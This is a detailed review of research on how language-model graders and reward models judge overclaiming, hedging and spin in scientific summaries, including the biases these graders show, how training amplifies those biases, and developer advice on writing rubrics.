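The figure of 26% to 73% for the worst three models is a net increase. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. When DeepSeek was simply asked for a summary, 46 of its summaries contained one, which is 26 more. The table instead counts individual summaries that were broader or narrower than their own abstract. A dash means the researchers did not try the accuracy prompt, which told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

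| Model | Broader, simple prompt | Narrower, simple prompt | Broader, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 8 |

Broadening was far more common than narrowing for all six. Across the whole study, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, though it seems to have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why it backfired. For the full articles, they also had summaries by medical experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in these.

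The coding is reliable partly because it follows the grammar, but this also limits what it measures. It ignored words such as "suggests" and "may", which many of the broadened conclusions still contained. Sentence B would also count as generalised, because "older adults who walk daily may have slightly better memory" is unquantified and in the present tense, though many editors would accept it because of the hedges. The researchers also compared each summary with the wording of the original without checking whether the original was justified, so a summary would pass if it repeated an exaggerated abstract and fail if it generalised from overwhelming evidence.

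### RIGOURATE: scoring overstatement from 0 to 1

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction are stronger than its methods and results allow. A score of 0 means that the evidence fully supports the claim as worded, and 1 means that the claim clearly overstates the evidence.

To build it, James and colleagues collected 872 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, along with their peer reviews. Eight models then did the annotation in three stages:

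1. They picked out the sentences that stated the authors' own findings or contributions, and a majority vote settled disagreements. This produced 10,641 claims.
2. For each claim, they selected the relevant sentences, tables and figures from the body of the paper, again by majority vote.
3. They scored each claim for overstatement, first from the paper alone and then again with each peer review as extra context.

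For the papers set aside for testing, the correct answer for each claim was the average of all its scores. Reading the reviews made the models slightly harsher, by 0.028 on average.

The researchers then trained one small model to find evidence and another to score claims. They measured the scoring with the concordance correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement with the averaged scores from 0.323 to 0.578, and its average error was 0.153. The best untrained models reached 0.493. A version trained without images reached 0.529, so the figures and tables seem to help a little.

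These results show that a small model can learn to imitate the average of the scores given by eight other models. The evidence that those scores are accurate comes from a much smaller test. Two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge rated 30 claims with their evidence, and Krippendorff's alpha between the models' scores and the human ratings was 0.62. This agreement is encouraging, but 30 claims are too few for a precise estimate, and all of them came from machine learning papers. Medical claims may be harder to judge because they raise questions about study design and causation.

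James and colleagues also tested whether the score responds to wording. They took a paper about how a model's numerical representations of sentences change during training and rewrote one of its claims at different strengths, keeping the evidence the same.

| Claim, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Observations "suggest" that movement towards the origin is one of several processes | 0.10 |
| "We find" that the representations move towards the origin | 0.20 |
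| Analyses indicate a "consistent" inward movement, which clarifies poorly represented regions | 0.60 |
| "We formally prove" that the representations converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The order is right, and the explanations are sensible. The objection to the last claim was that the paper contained experiments but no formal proof. But this is one example, and a model could produce the same order from the words "suggest" and "prove" alone, without using the evidence.

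A developer can check whether the grader uses the evidence by keeping the sentence the same and changing the study. "Walking improves memory in older people" should get a bad score when its source is an observational study and a much better one when its source is a large randomised trial. If the two scores are about the same, the grader is scoring the tone without using the evidence.

RIGOURATE has no score for underclaims. Sentence D overstates nothing, so it would presumably score close to 0, the best possible result.

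### SmoothScore: searching for evidence on both sides

A report that draws on 20 papers often has to deal with conflicting results. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for conclusions that hide such conflicts. A smoothed claim has some support in the sources, but it is stronger or broader than the sources as a whole justify. Checking that each claim has a supporting source can miss this, because every cited paper may contain some results that support the claim and others that limit it.

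Their grader, SmoothScore, works in five steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with all their hedges and conditions.
2. It searches each cited document twice. One search looks for evidence that supports the claim, and the other takes a sceptic's view and looks for anything that contradicts or limits it.
3. It lists the aspects of the claim that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance, and merges duplicates.
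4. It sorts the evidence from both searches by aspect, so that findings on the same point appear together.
5. A stronger model, GPT-5, reads the claim and the sorted evidence and gives a score from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the claim fit the evidence. The examples here are invented.

| Score | Change needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "In this study, daily walkers had slightly better memory scores." |
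| 2 | Add a caveat | "In this study, daily walkers had better memory scores." The difference was small. |
| 3 | Revise the scope, certainty or causal wording | "Walking slightly improves memory in older adults." The study found only a link. |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the conclusion | "Studies agree that daily walkers have better memory." Half of the cited studies found no difference. |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion | "Walking prevents dementia." The study did not measure dementia. |

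The prompt also explains what evidence can refute a claim. A few failures don't refute "X can work", but one sound counterexample refutes "X always works". To refute "X generally works", the evidence has to show how common the failures are. The grader must not simply count items for and against. In one example, the claim was that reinforcement learning, a training method, would become a mainstream part of building reasoning models. The searches found 61 items that supported the claim and 77 that opposed or limited it. The claim still scored 2, because most of the objections were about where the method works, not whether it would become common.

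The rubric is less clear about how to score causal claims. It lists a wrong causal attribution as a reason to revise the claim, which scores a 3. But a later rule gives a 5 if the evidence never establishes the main point, and a grader could reasonably apply that rule to "walking improves memory". A developer who adapts this rubric for medical summaries should state which rule applies.

### What SmoothScore found

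Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems that search for sources and write reports with citations. The table shows the results on 65 questions about AI research. A score of 3 or more means the claim needs at least a revision.

| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
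| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

Results on three other sets of questions were similar, and every system had at least 22% of its claims at 3 or above on every set. Three patterns recurred. Some reports combined separate findings into a conclusion that no source had tested, such as a claim that three ways of saving computation would work well together. Some turned a result from one setting into a general rule. Some used conclusive language, such as saying that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem it only reduces.

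Gemini Deep Research cited about 39 documents per report and Luna about nine, so the sceptical search had far more text in which to find objections to Gemini's reports, which could have inflated Gemini's scores. But within each system, reports with more citations hardly scored worse (the average correlation was 0.03), which suggests that the number of documents isn't the main reason.

To check the grader, two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them.

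| Compared with the first annotator | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 58% | 96% |
| GPT-5 (the grader) | 56% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 56% |

GPT-5 agreed with the first annotator about as often as the second annotator did. However, that annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more. If the annotator is right, more than a third of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. The annotator may also have flagged some claims that GPT-5 passed, so the true rate of smoothing could be lower or higher than the published figures.

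The other two graders ranked the claims in roughly the same order but were much harsher. Luna's claims scored an average of 1.96 from the annotator, 1.71 from GPT-5 and 2.88 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the percentage of claims above a cut-off depends heavily on which model does the grading. GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems. It scored DR Tulu's claims 0.89 points above Luna's, while the annotator scored them 0.20 points above. Some of this may be chance, because there were only about 24 claims per system, but the order of the systems is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

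A separate test suggests that the two searches find useful material. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to revise its reports using evidence from the searches, the reports' scores on an expert-written rubric rose by 12.0 points. The scores rose by 9.7 points when the model received the full documents instead, and by 1.1 points when it received no extra material.

### Instructions and full documents

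Smoothing may happen partly because the systems read so little of what they cite. On the AI research questions, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and relied on short search extracts for the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, although nobody outside Anthropic can see how much text its search tool had already supplied.

Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents, extra instructions, or both. The instructions were to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only when the sources clearly justified it. The table gives the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

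| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change helped a little on its own, and together they more than halved the problem. This makes sense because a model can't report a limitation it has never read, and it may leave out one it has read unless asked to include it.

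The result also seems to conflict with that of Peters and Chin-Yee, whose accuracy prompt backfired. However, their prompt, "Do not introduce any inaccuracies", didn't specify what counts as inaccurate, while Singha Roy and colleagues named the mistakes to avoid. Singha Roy and colleagues also used newer models and a different task, so the comparison can't show that the wording explains the different results.

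There are two reasons to treat the improvement with some caution. The instructions closely resemble the grader's rubric, so the improvement may partly reflect a style that the grader scores highly, along with better judgement. SmoothScore also checks only for claims that are too strong, so a model that hedged everything would score well. The paper's examples are mostly reassuring about excessive hedging. One report first said that a system should never permanently freeze what it has learned, but the revised version listed freezing as one of several options, which the sources supported. To be certain that a model isn't hedging too much, a developer would also need a score for underclaims.

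### What a grader misses when it sees only the abstract

Full papers are long and often behind paywalls, so many graders see only the abstract. The abstract is a poor measure of evidence strength because authors write it to present their findings and usually discuss the limitations elsewhere. James and colleagues also object to checking scientific claims against abstracts, because abstracts can leave out important details and may be overstated.

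Thelwall tested whether a model would rate the strength of the same finding differently in different parts of a paper. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, received full articles from eight journals and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. Between 193 and 2,955 articles per journal had all three ratings. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the claim was similarly strong in all three sections.

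The scores came from one model and were not checked by humans. The model rated all three sections in the same reply, so an expectation that discussions are cautious may have influenced the scores. Thelwall argues that human ratings were unnecessary because the question was how a model would interpret the text. That is reasonable for predicting what a model will pass on to its users, but it does not show whether experts would see the same difference.

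A grader that relies on the abstract can make errors in both directions. Suppose the abstract of the walking study read "walking improves memory", but according to the discussion section, the walkers were healthier from the start. The grader would pass an overclaim copied from the abstract because the wording matched, and it might mark down a generator that read the whole paper and correctly wrote "may be linked to" for underclaiming.

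The same uncertainty affects comparisons between papers and the press. Pei and Jurgens matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with news reports of the same findings and estimated that the news versions sounded less certain. The journalists may have been too cautious, or the abstracts too bold, but the study doesn't show which because it compared only the wording.

A developer who can't supply the whole paper should at least give the grader the study design, the main results with their uncertainty intervals, and the stated limitations. If only the abstract is available, the grader can still report whether a summary's claims are stronger or weaker than the abstract's. The developer should label this score as a comparison with the abstract, because it doesn't show whether the evidence supports either text.

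## How cautious or confident wording sways the grader

Under the sample rubric, the grader should ignore the strength of the wording when it scores accuracy, but it may fail to. It could mark sentence B from the walking study ("The study suggested that older adults who walk daily may have slightly better memory") as less accurate just because it sounds unsure. To test for this, researchers change how certain a text sounds without changing its facts, then check whether the verdict changes.

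### The EMBER test

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of whether cautious or confident wording sways AI graders. It starts with 2,000 answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a reference answer and a human verdict on whether the answer is correct. GPT-4o added hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" to one version of each answer and boosters such as "I am confident that" to another, using the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that language models used most often. People checked the results, and five AI graders then marked the answers right or wrong.

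The table shows how often each grader's verdict matched the human one on the 1,000 answers written by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct.

| Grader | Correct, plain | Correct, with booster | Correct, with hedge | Wrong, plain | Wrong, with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
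| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Hedges made four of the five graders more likely to call an answer wrong, whether or not it was, so their accuracy fell on correct answers and rose on wrong ones. Hedges made the fifth grader, GPT-4 Turbo, slightly more likely to accept an answer. Boosters had less effect than hedges on most of the graders.

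Human accuracy varied much less. On a sample of 100 answers, it was 87.3% for the plain versions, 87.3% with boosters and 87.0% with hedges. These figures combine correct and wrong answers, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. But GPT-4o's accuracy, combined in the same way across all 2,000 answers, still falls from about 90% to 80%.

The bias was smaller when GPT-4o compared a right answer with a wrong one. It chose the right answer 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 88.3% when only the right answer was hedged, and 96.2% when only the wrong answer was.

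Hedges had a much larger effect when the grader compared answers from two models. With Llama 3 70B as the grader, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Hedging had lowered the same grader's accuracy on single correct answers by only 3 points. In the comparison, both answers could be right or both wrong, and tone presumably often decided the result when the grader detected few other differences.

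The hedges in EMBER mostly express doubt about the generator's own knowledge, so the results don't show that these graders would penalise wording such as "the study suggested". Some are also extreme. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict examiner might not count as an answer.

### Newer graders and hedged image descriptions

The graders in EMBER are now old, and a test of newer ones suggests the opposite. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 model-written answers to questions about images, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added a standard opening and a sentence of filler. Three graders scored both versions.

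| Grader | Average score, original | Average score, edited | Flagged as containing invented content, original | Flagged, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 64% | 60% |

The rise in scores was statistically significant for all three graders. The number of flagged answers fell only slightly, by one to three out of 96.

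Liang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to a bias towards style, but hedging may not be the main cause. The edited answers were also longer and opened more formally, and the experiment didn't test the three changes separately.

Some leniency towards hedged errors may also be reasonable. If an image contains no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a smaller mistake than "there is a dog". More than half of the original answers had been flagged, so many of the hedges probably softened false claims. The change in score is therefore an error if the score should measure accuracy regardless of how strongly claims are worded, but not if it should measure hedging.

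### Assertive wording and the order of the grader's work

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, made text more confident instead of more cautious. Most of their experiments used two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. They rewrote one of the two summaries in a more assertive tone, kept its facts the same, and asked five small open models to choose the better one, using three procedures:

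- **Direct verdict:** the grader chooses a summary and briefly explains why.
- **Criteria first:** the grader considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then chooses.
- **Evidence first:** the grader writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages behind them. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can't change, and the scores determine the winner.

The table gives the range across the five models. A shift of 0.10 means the assertive summary won 10 more of every 100 comparisons than before the rewrite.

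| Procedure | Shift towards the assertive summary | Explanations that reflected its confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.04 to 0.11 | 48% to 67% |
| Criteria first | 0.08 to 0.14 | 50% to 70% |
| Evidence first | 0.00 to 0.02 | 18% to 26% |

Naming the criteria didn't make the graders less susceptible to an assertive tone and may have made them more so. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that this tone earned extra credit on criteria such as fluency. Asking for evidence first nearly removed the effect.

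Part of the improvement could come from graders calling more ties. When the summaries were equivalent and had no labels, graders called a tie in 82% to 94% of cases under the evidence-first procedure and almost never under the direct one. A grader that usually calls a tie has fewer chances to favour the assertive text. But ties can't be the whole explanation, because the criteria-first graders called a tie in 71% to 84% of cases and were still the most easily swayed.

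The study has no confidence intervals, so the difference between the first two procedures may be noise. The evidence-first procedure also changed several things at once, including the quotations, the separate scores and the order of the steps. Still, the procedure is easy to adopt. For a summary of the walking study, the grader would have to quote "nobody told the participants whether to walk" before scoring the word "improves".

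### Graders agree on who hedges, but not on who should

A grader's choice between a confident answer and a cautious one also depends on how much weight it gives each quality. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers. The models chose the better answer overall and, in separate calls, compared the two on 87 traits, including hedging and calibration (whether an answer's confidence is justified).

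The table shows how often two graders agreed about a trait when they preferred different answers overall. Chance agreement would be 50%. The figures come from 19 of the graders and include only comparisons in which each grader gave the same verdict whichever answer came first.

| Trait | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging limitations | 95% |
| Hedging | 93% |
| Assertiveness | 88% |
| Factual accuracy | 64% |
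| Calibration | 63% |

Graders easily identify which of two answers hedges more, but they often disagree about which has the right amount of confidence. For scientific text, whether the confidence is right matters more than which answer hedges more.

Cao and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicted each grader's overall choices from its own trait judgements, using one weight per trait to estimate how much that trait counted. The weight on calibration varied about five times as much between graders as it would have if they all had the same priorities. A developer who replaces one grader with another could therefore see a cautious generator move up or down the rankings even though its text hasn't changed.

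One remedy is to ask the grader about each trait separately and use expert labels to choose the weights. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to the reference verdicts in each of their 17 datasets, average agreement with those verdicts on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 graders improved. The pairs were mostly general chatbot answers and the graders had no rubric, so the gain for scientific summaries could differ.

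### Spin in medical abstracts

Confident wording can also reach the grader through the source. In medical research, spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial showed. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that spin appears in about 60% of abstracts for trials that found no significant effect on their main outcome.

Researchers tested 22 models on 30 cancer-trial abstracts that contained spin. An earlier study had produced a version of each abstract without the spin. In one pair, "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B" became "Treatment A was not more effective than comparator B".

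In the earlier study, clinicians and cancer researchers rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by 0.71 points on average, and it raised the ratings given by each of the 22 models by more than that.

Many of the models could recognise spin when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time about whether an abstract contained spin, and the models averaged 67%. But even the models that were right more than 80% of the time raised their ratings of spun abstracts more than the experts did. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader that detects spin will also allow for it. The prompt should ask about spin explicitly, and Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce its effect.

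The comparison may exaggerate the models' weakness, because some rewritten abstracts contained extra results as well as plainer wording. In the pair quoted above, the version without spin added the death rates and another outcome on which the treatments did not differ significantly. A reader who lowers the rating after seeing those results is responding partly to the added evidence. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

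Spin also carried over into plain-language summaries. Yun and colleagues asked each of the 22 models to summarise both versions of every abstract for a fifth-grader (a child of about ten). Three models then rated the treatment's benefit from the summaries alone. They gave higher ratings to summaries of spun abstracts, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, so the summaries must have preserved some difference between the abstracts. The results don't show how far patients would be misled, because no people rated the summaries and the size of the gap depended mainly on which model did the rating.

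To catch spin copied from an abstract, the grader needs the numerical result for the trial's main outcome and an instruction to trust that result over the authors' conclusion.

### Reward models and the penalty for uncertainty

A bias matters more in a reward model, because developers use its scores to train a generator. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the generator learns to hedge less.

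Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on four sets of questions that covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer came in a direct form ("The answer is...") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). They argue that a good reward model should rank the four possible answers in this order:

1. correct and direct
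2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct.

All five reward models departed from this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, they chose correctly 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, than when both were direct. They also tended to prefer the direct form of a wrong answer to the hedged form. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models chose the hedged form of a wrong answer less than 6% of the time.

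Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction that represents hedging. The correction removes the part of each answer's list that lies along this direction:

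corrected list = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the original list, p is the hedging direction scaled to length 1, and p · h measures how much of h lies along p. For example, if h were (3, 4) and its first number represented hedging, p would be (1, 0) and the corrected list would be (0, 4).

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model lost when the correct answer was hedged. A negative number means accuracy was higher with the hedge.

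| Reward model | Loss before correction | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The correction did little harm elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1% both before and after. The remaining preference for direct answers also depended more on whether the model could identify the correct answer. On one set of questions, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen 8B preferred the direct form fell from 95.0% to 72.0% when it could identify the correct answer, and from 78.9% to 32.4% when it couldn't.

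But the right strength of the correction varies by model. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues used answers that stated low, medium or high confidence. They measured the correlation between the confidence level that a reward model scored highest and whether the model could identify the correct answer. A full-strength correction for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen 8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama 8B. For Skywork-Llama, the correction seems to have removed useful information along with the bias.

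A developer who wants to reward good hedging in scientific text needs a reward model that can detect hedges. A model that can't would have trouble telling "walking improves memory" from "walking may improve memory", and a generator trained on its scores would have no reason to choose the version that fits the evidence.

### How training magnifies a small preference

Training can turn a slight bias in a grader into a strong habit in a generator. In a common form of training, the generator tries to earn high scores but pays a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible result:

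new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", e is about 2.718, and β sets the size of the penalty. A small β lets the generator change a lot.

Suppose a generator summarises the walking study with the well-hedged sentence B 80% of the time and with sentence A ("The study demonstrated that walking improves memory in older people") the other 20%. The grader scores A half a point higher because of its confident tone. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the generator now writes the overclaim 65% of the time.

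A grader that favours hedges would push the generator to hedge more, and Liang and colleagues found evidence of this in models that describe images. They examined a public dataset of descriptions rated by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred descriptions contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small open model, to favour the preferred kind of description, and counted the hedges in its answers to three sets of test questions.

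| | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suggests" and its variants | 118 | 364 | 3.1 |
| All hedges | 1,874 | 4,263 | 2.3 |

On one set of questions, the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. The counts in the table are totals, so longer answers could account for some of the increase.

GPT-4V may have preferred the hedged descriptions because they were more accurate. To test this, Liang and colleagues relabelled the data with a different measure, which checks whether the concepts a description activates inside the model also appear when the model processes the image. Under these labels, the preferred descriptions had only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. If the new measure is a good guide to accuracy, this suggests that GPT-4V favoured hedged wording more than accuracy would explain.

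A generator that has learned to use "suggests" everywhere will also hedge plain facts, as in "the study suggested that 412 adults took part". Anyone who counts hedges would see the increase in "suggests" as progress.

### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues show that subtracting one of a grader's biases from its score can make a different bias worse, an effect they call reward bias substitution. It happens because the features that a grader wrongly rewards or penalises tend to occur together. Hedges make text longer, for example, so a penalty for length also penalises hedging.

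They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a reward model and a penalty for long answers:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The researchers set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 0, 4 or 8 and trained the model four times at each setting. If a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes ten tokens, dropping it gains the generator 0.8 points when λ is 8. The gain is even larger if the reward model scores hedged text lower. The table compares the results for λ = 0 and λ = 8.

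| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and got more trivia questions wrong. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success.

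This result comes from one small generator trained with one reward model, and the increase in confidence is modest. Shorter answers may also have reduced accuracy directly by leaving less room to work through a question, but that would not explain why stated confidence rose.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing the corrected grader on a fixed set of texts can't rule out substitution, where one bias replaces another, because training leads the generator to write different texts. They surveyed 30 published papers on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without substitution. They recommend measuring what the generator writes under the corrected scores, including its length, its confidence and its tendency to agree with the user. A check that takes less computing is to generate many answers to each question and see how the highest-scoring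 ones differ from the rest.

Length limits are common for patient summaries, so the same problem could easily arise there. Sentence A has 10 words and sentence B has 14. The extra words help describe who walked, how often, how certain the finding is and how small the difference was. A developer who adds a reward for brevity should check that the generator isn't shortening its text by cutting "may" and "slightly".

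### Wording the rubric

The hedging criterion should reward the match between a claim and its evidence, and the number of hedges should not affect the score. For summaries of research, the instruction could read:

> First quote the parts of the source that show the study's design and main results. Then compare each claim with them. Give full marks if the claim is as strong as the evidence allows, and lower the score if it is stronger or weaker than that. Do not raise or lower the score just because the text contains a hedge. A direct report of what happened in the study does not need one.

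The accuracy criterion should keep the sample rubric's note about ignoring how strongly claims are worded.

Instructions like these may not be enough. The EMBER researchers tried several ways of prompting their graders, and some reduced the bias, but none removed it. A developer should therefore test the finished rubric on expert-approved sentences rewritten at different levels of certainty. The examples below are invented for the walking study.

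| Version | Accuracy score | Hedging score |
|---|---|---|
| "In this study, daily walkers had slightly better memory scores." | Full marks | Full marks |
| "In this study, daily walkers may possibly have had slightly better memory scores." | Full marks | Lower, because the study did observe the difference |
| "This study proves beyond doubt that daily walkers have slightly better memory." | Full marks | Lower, because one study can't prove this for all daily walkers |

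If the accuracy score changes from row to row, tone is affecting the grade. If the second version scores higher on hedging than the first, the grader is rewarding hedges whether or not the evidence calls for them.

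## Unstable verdicts, self-preference and credit for style

Tone can change a grade even when the facts stay the same. A grader may also score the same text differently on a second call, favour text that it or a related model wrote, or give a higher accuracy score because the text is well organised. All of these can distort the scores for accuracy, audience fit and hedging.

### Repeated calls and changed formatting

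A grader's verdict is partly random because the model normally picks each token at random, weighted by its probability. If "pass" has a probability of 0.95, two calls will disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If it has a probability of 0.55, they will disagree 49.5% of the time. A developer can turn off this random selection by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, but small numerical differences between runs can still change a close verdict.

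*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how often nine graders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI changed their verdicts. The 14 tasks included deciding whether a reply was harmful and how much an answer about politics hedged. The researchers sent each request ten times, then ten more times with random characters added to the instructions. They also swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Across the three tests, the graders changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on average. The rates for ordinary text are probably lower, because the researchers chose items that graders were likely to find uncertain. On five-point scales, however, they counted only changes of two points or more.

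Changes in formatting can affect a grade more than changes in wording. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from RAND that alters a text in ways that shouldn't affect its grade, then checks whether the grade stays the same. In tests on school essays and replies to harmful requests, the four graders did worst when the software changed only blank lines, spaces or indentation. Paraphrasing affected the graders less, though on the essays, scored from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a paraphrase the expected score only 40% of the time. Most of the misses on essays were probably small, since the graders' average error was between 0.23 and 0.48 points. Each test used only ten texts, so a single text could move a result by ten percentage points.

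Text copied from a PDF often has stray line breaks, so a program should clean up the spacing before grading. The effects of prompt wording are harder to correct. In their review of healthcare studies, Li and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt altered graders' strictness, the spread of their scores and the quality of their explanations. A developer can grade a sample of texts with several paraphrases of the prompt and use the spread of scores across paraphrases as a rough margin of error.

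### Challenging the verdict

Graders' verdicts are much less stable when challenged. In *Jagged Judges*, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts after one scripted challenge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. Under sustained scripted pressure, the nine graders changed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts. When another model argued against them for up to ten turns, they changed between 62% and 91%. On tasks with known answers, these changes made the verdicts less accurate overall.

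The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed when the graders judged hedging in answers about politics.

| Challenge | Yes/no verdict | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 12% | 13% |
| Counterargument | 30% | 11% |
| Appeal to an expert | 39% | 16% |
| False claim that other reviewers disagree | 54% | 32% |
| Another model argues the opposite | 64% | 72% |

The five-point scale looks steadier against the scripted challenges partly because a change of one point didn't count.

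Most automatic graders give one verdict and never receive an objection, so an editor is more likely to see the 2% to 9% rates. Pressure matters when a writer disputes a grade in a chat, or when a generator can reply to its grader. Adding any new evidence to the source and starting a new call is safer than continuing the argument.

A grader that gives the same verdict when asked again may still change it easily under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine graders when the researchers only repeated or trivially changed the request, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Disagreement among the nine graders' first verdicts was the best of the easily obtained warning signs, so a developer has reason to send split decisions to a person.

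### Errors that repetition can't fix

When a grader disagrees with an expert, it may have misjudged the text, given an unstable verdict or replied in a form the program can't read. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in five biomedical tasks. They made pairs of better and worse answers by altering existing data, for example by deleting details of a trial's participants or changing a number in a clinical calculation, so they knew the correct verdict without new expert labels. Each grader judged each of about 3,000 pairs three times.

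They measured instability as follows:

instability = share of pairs with at least one correct verdict − share with three correct verdicts

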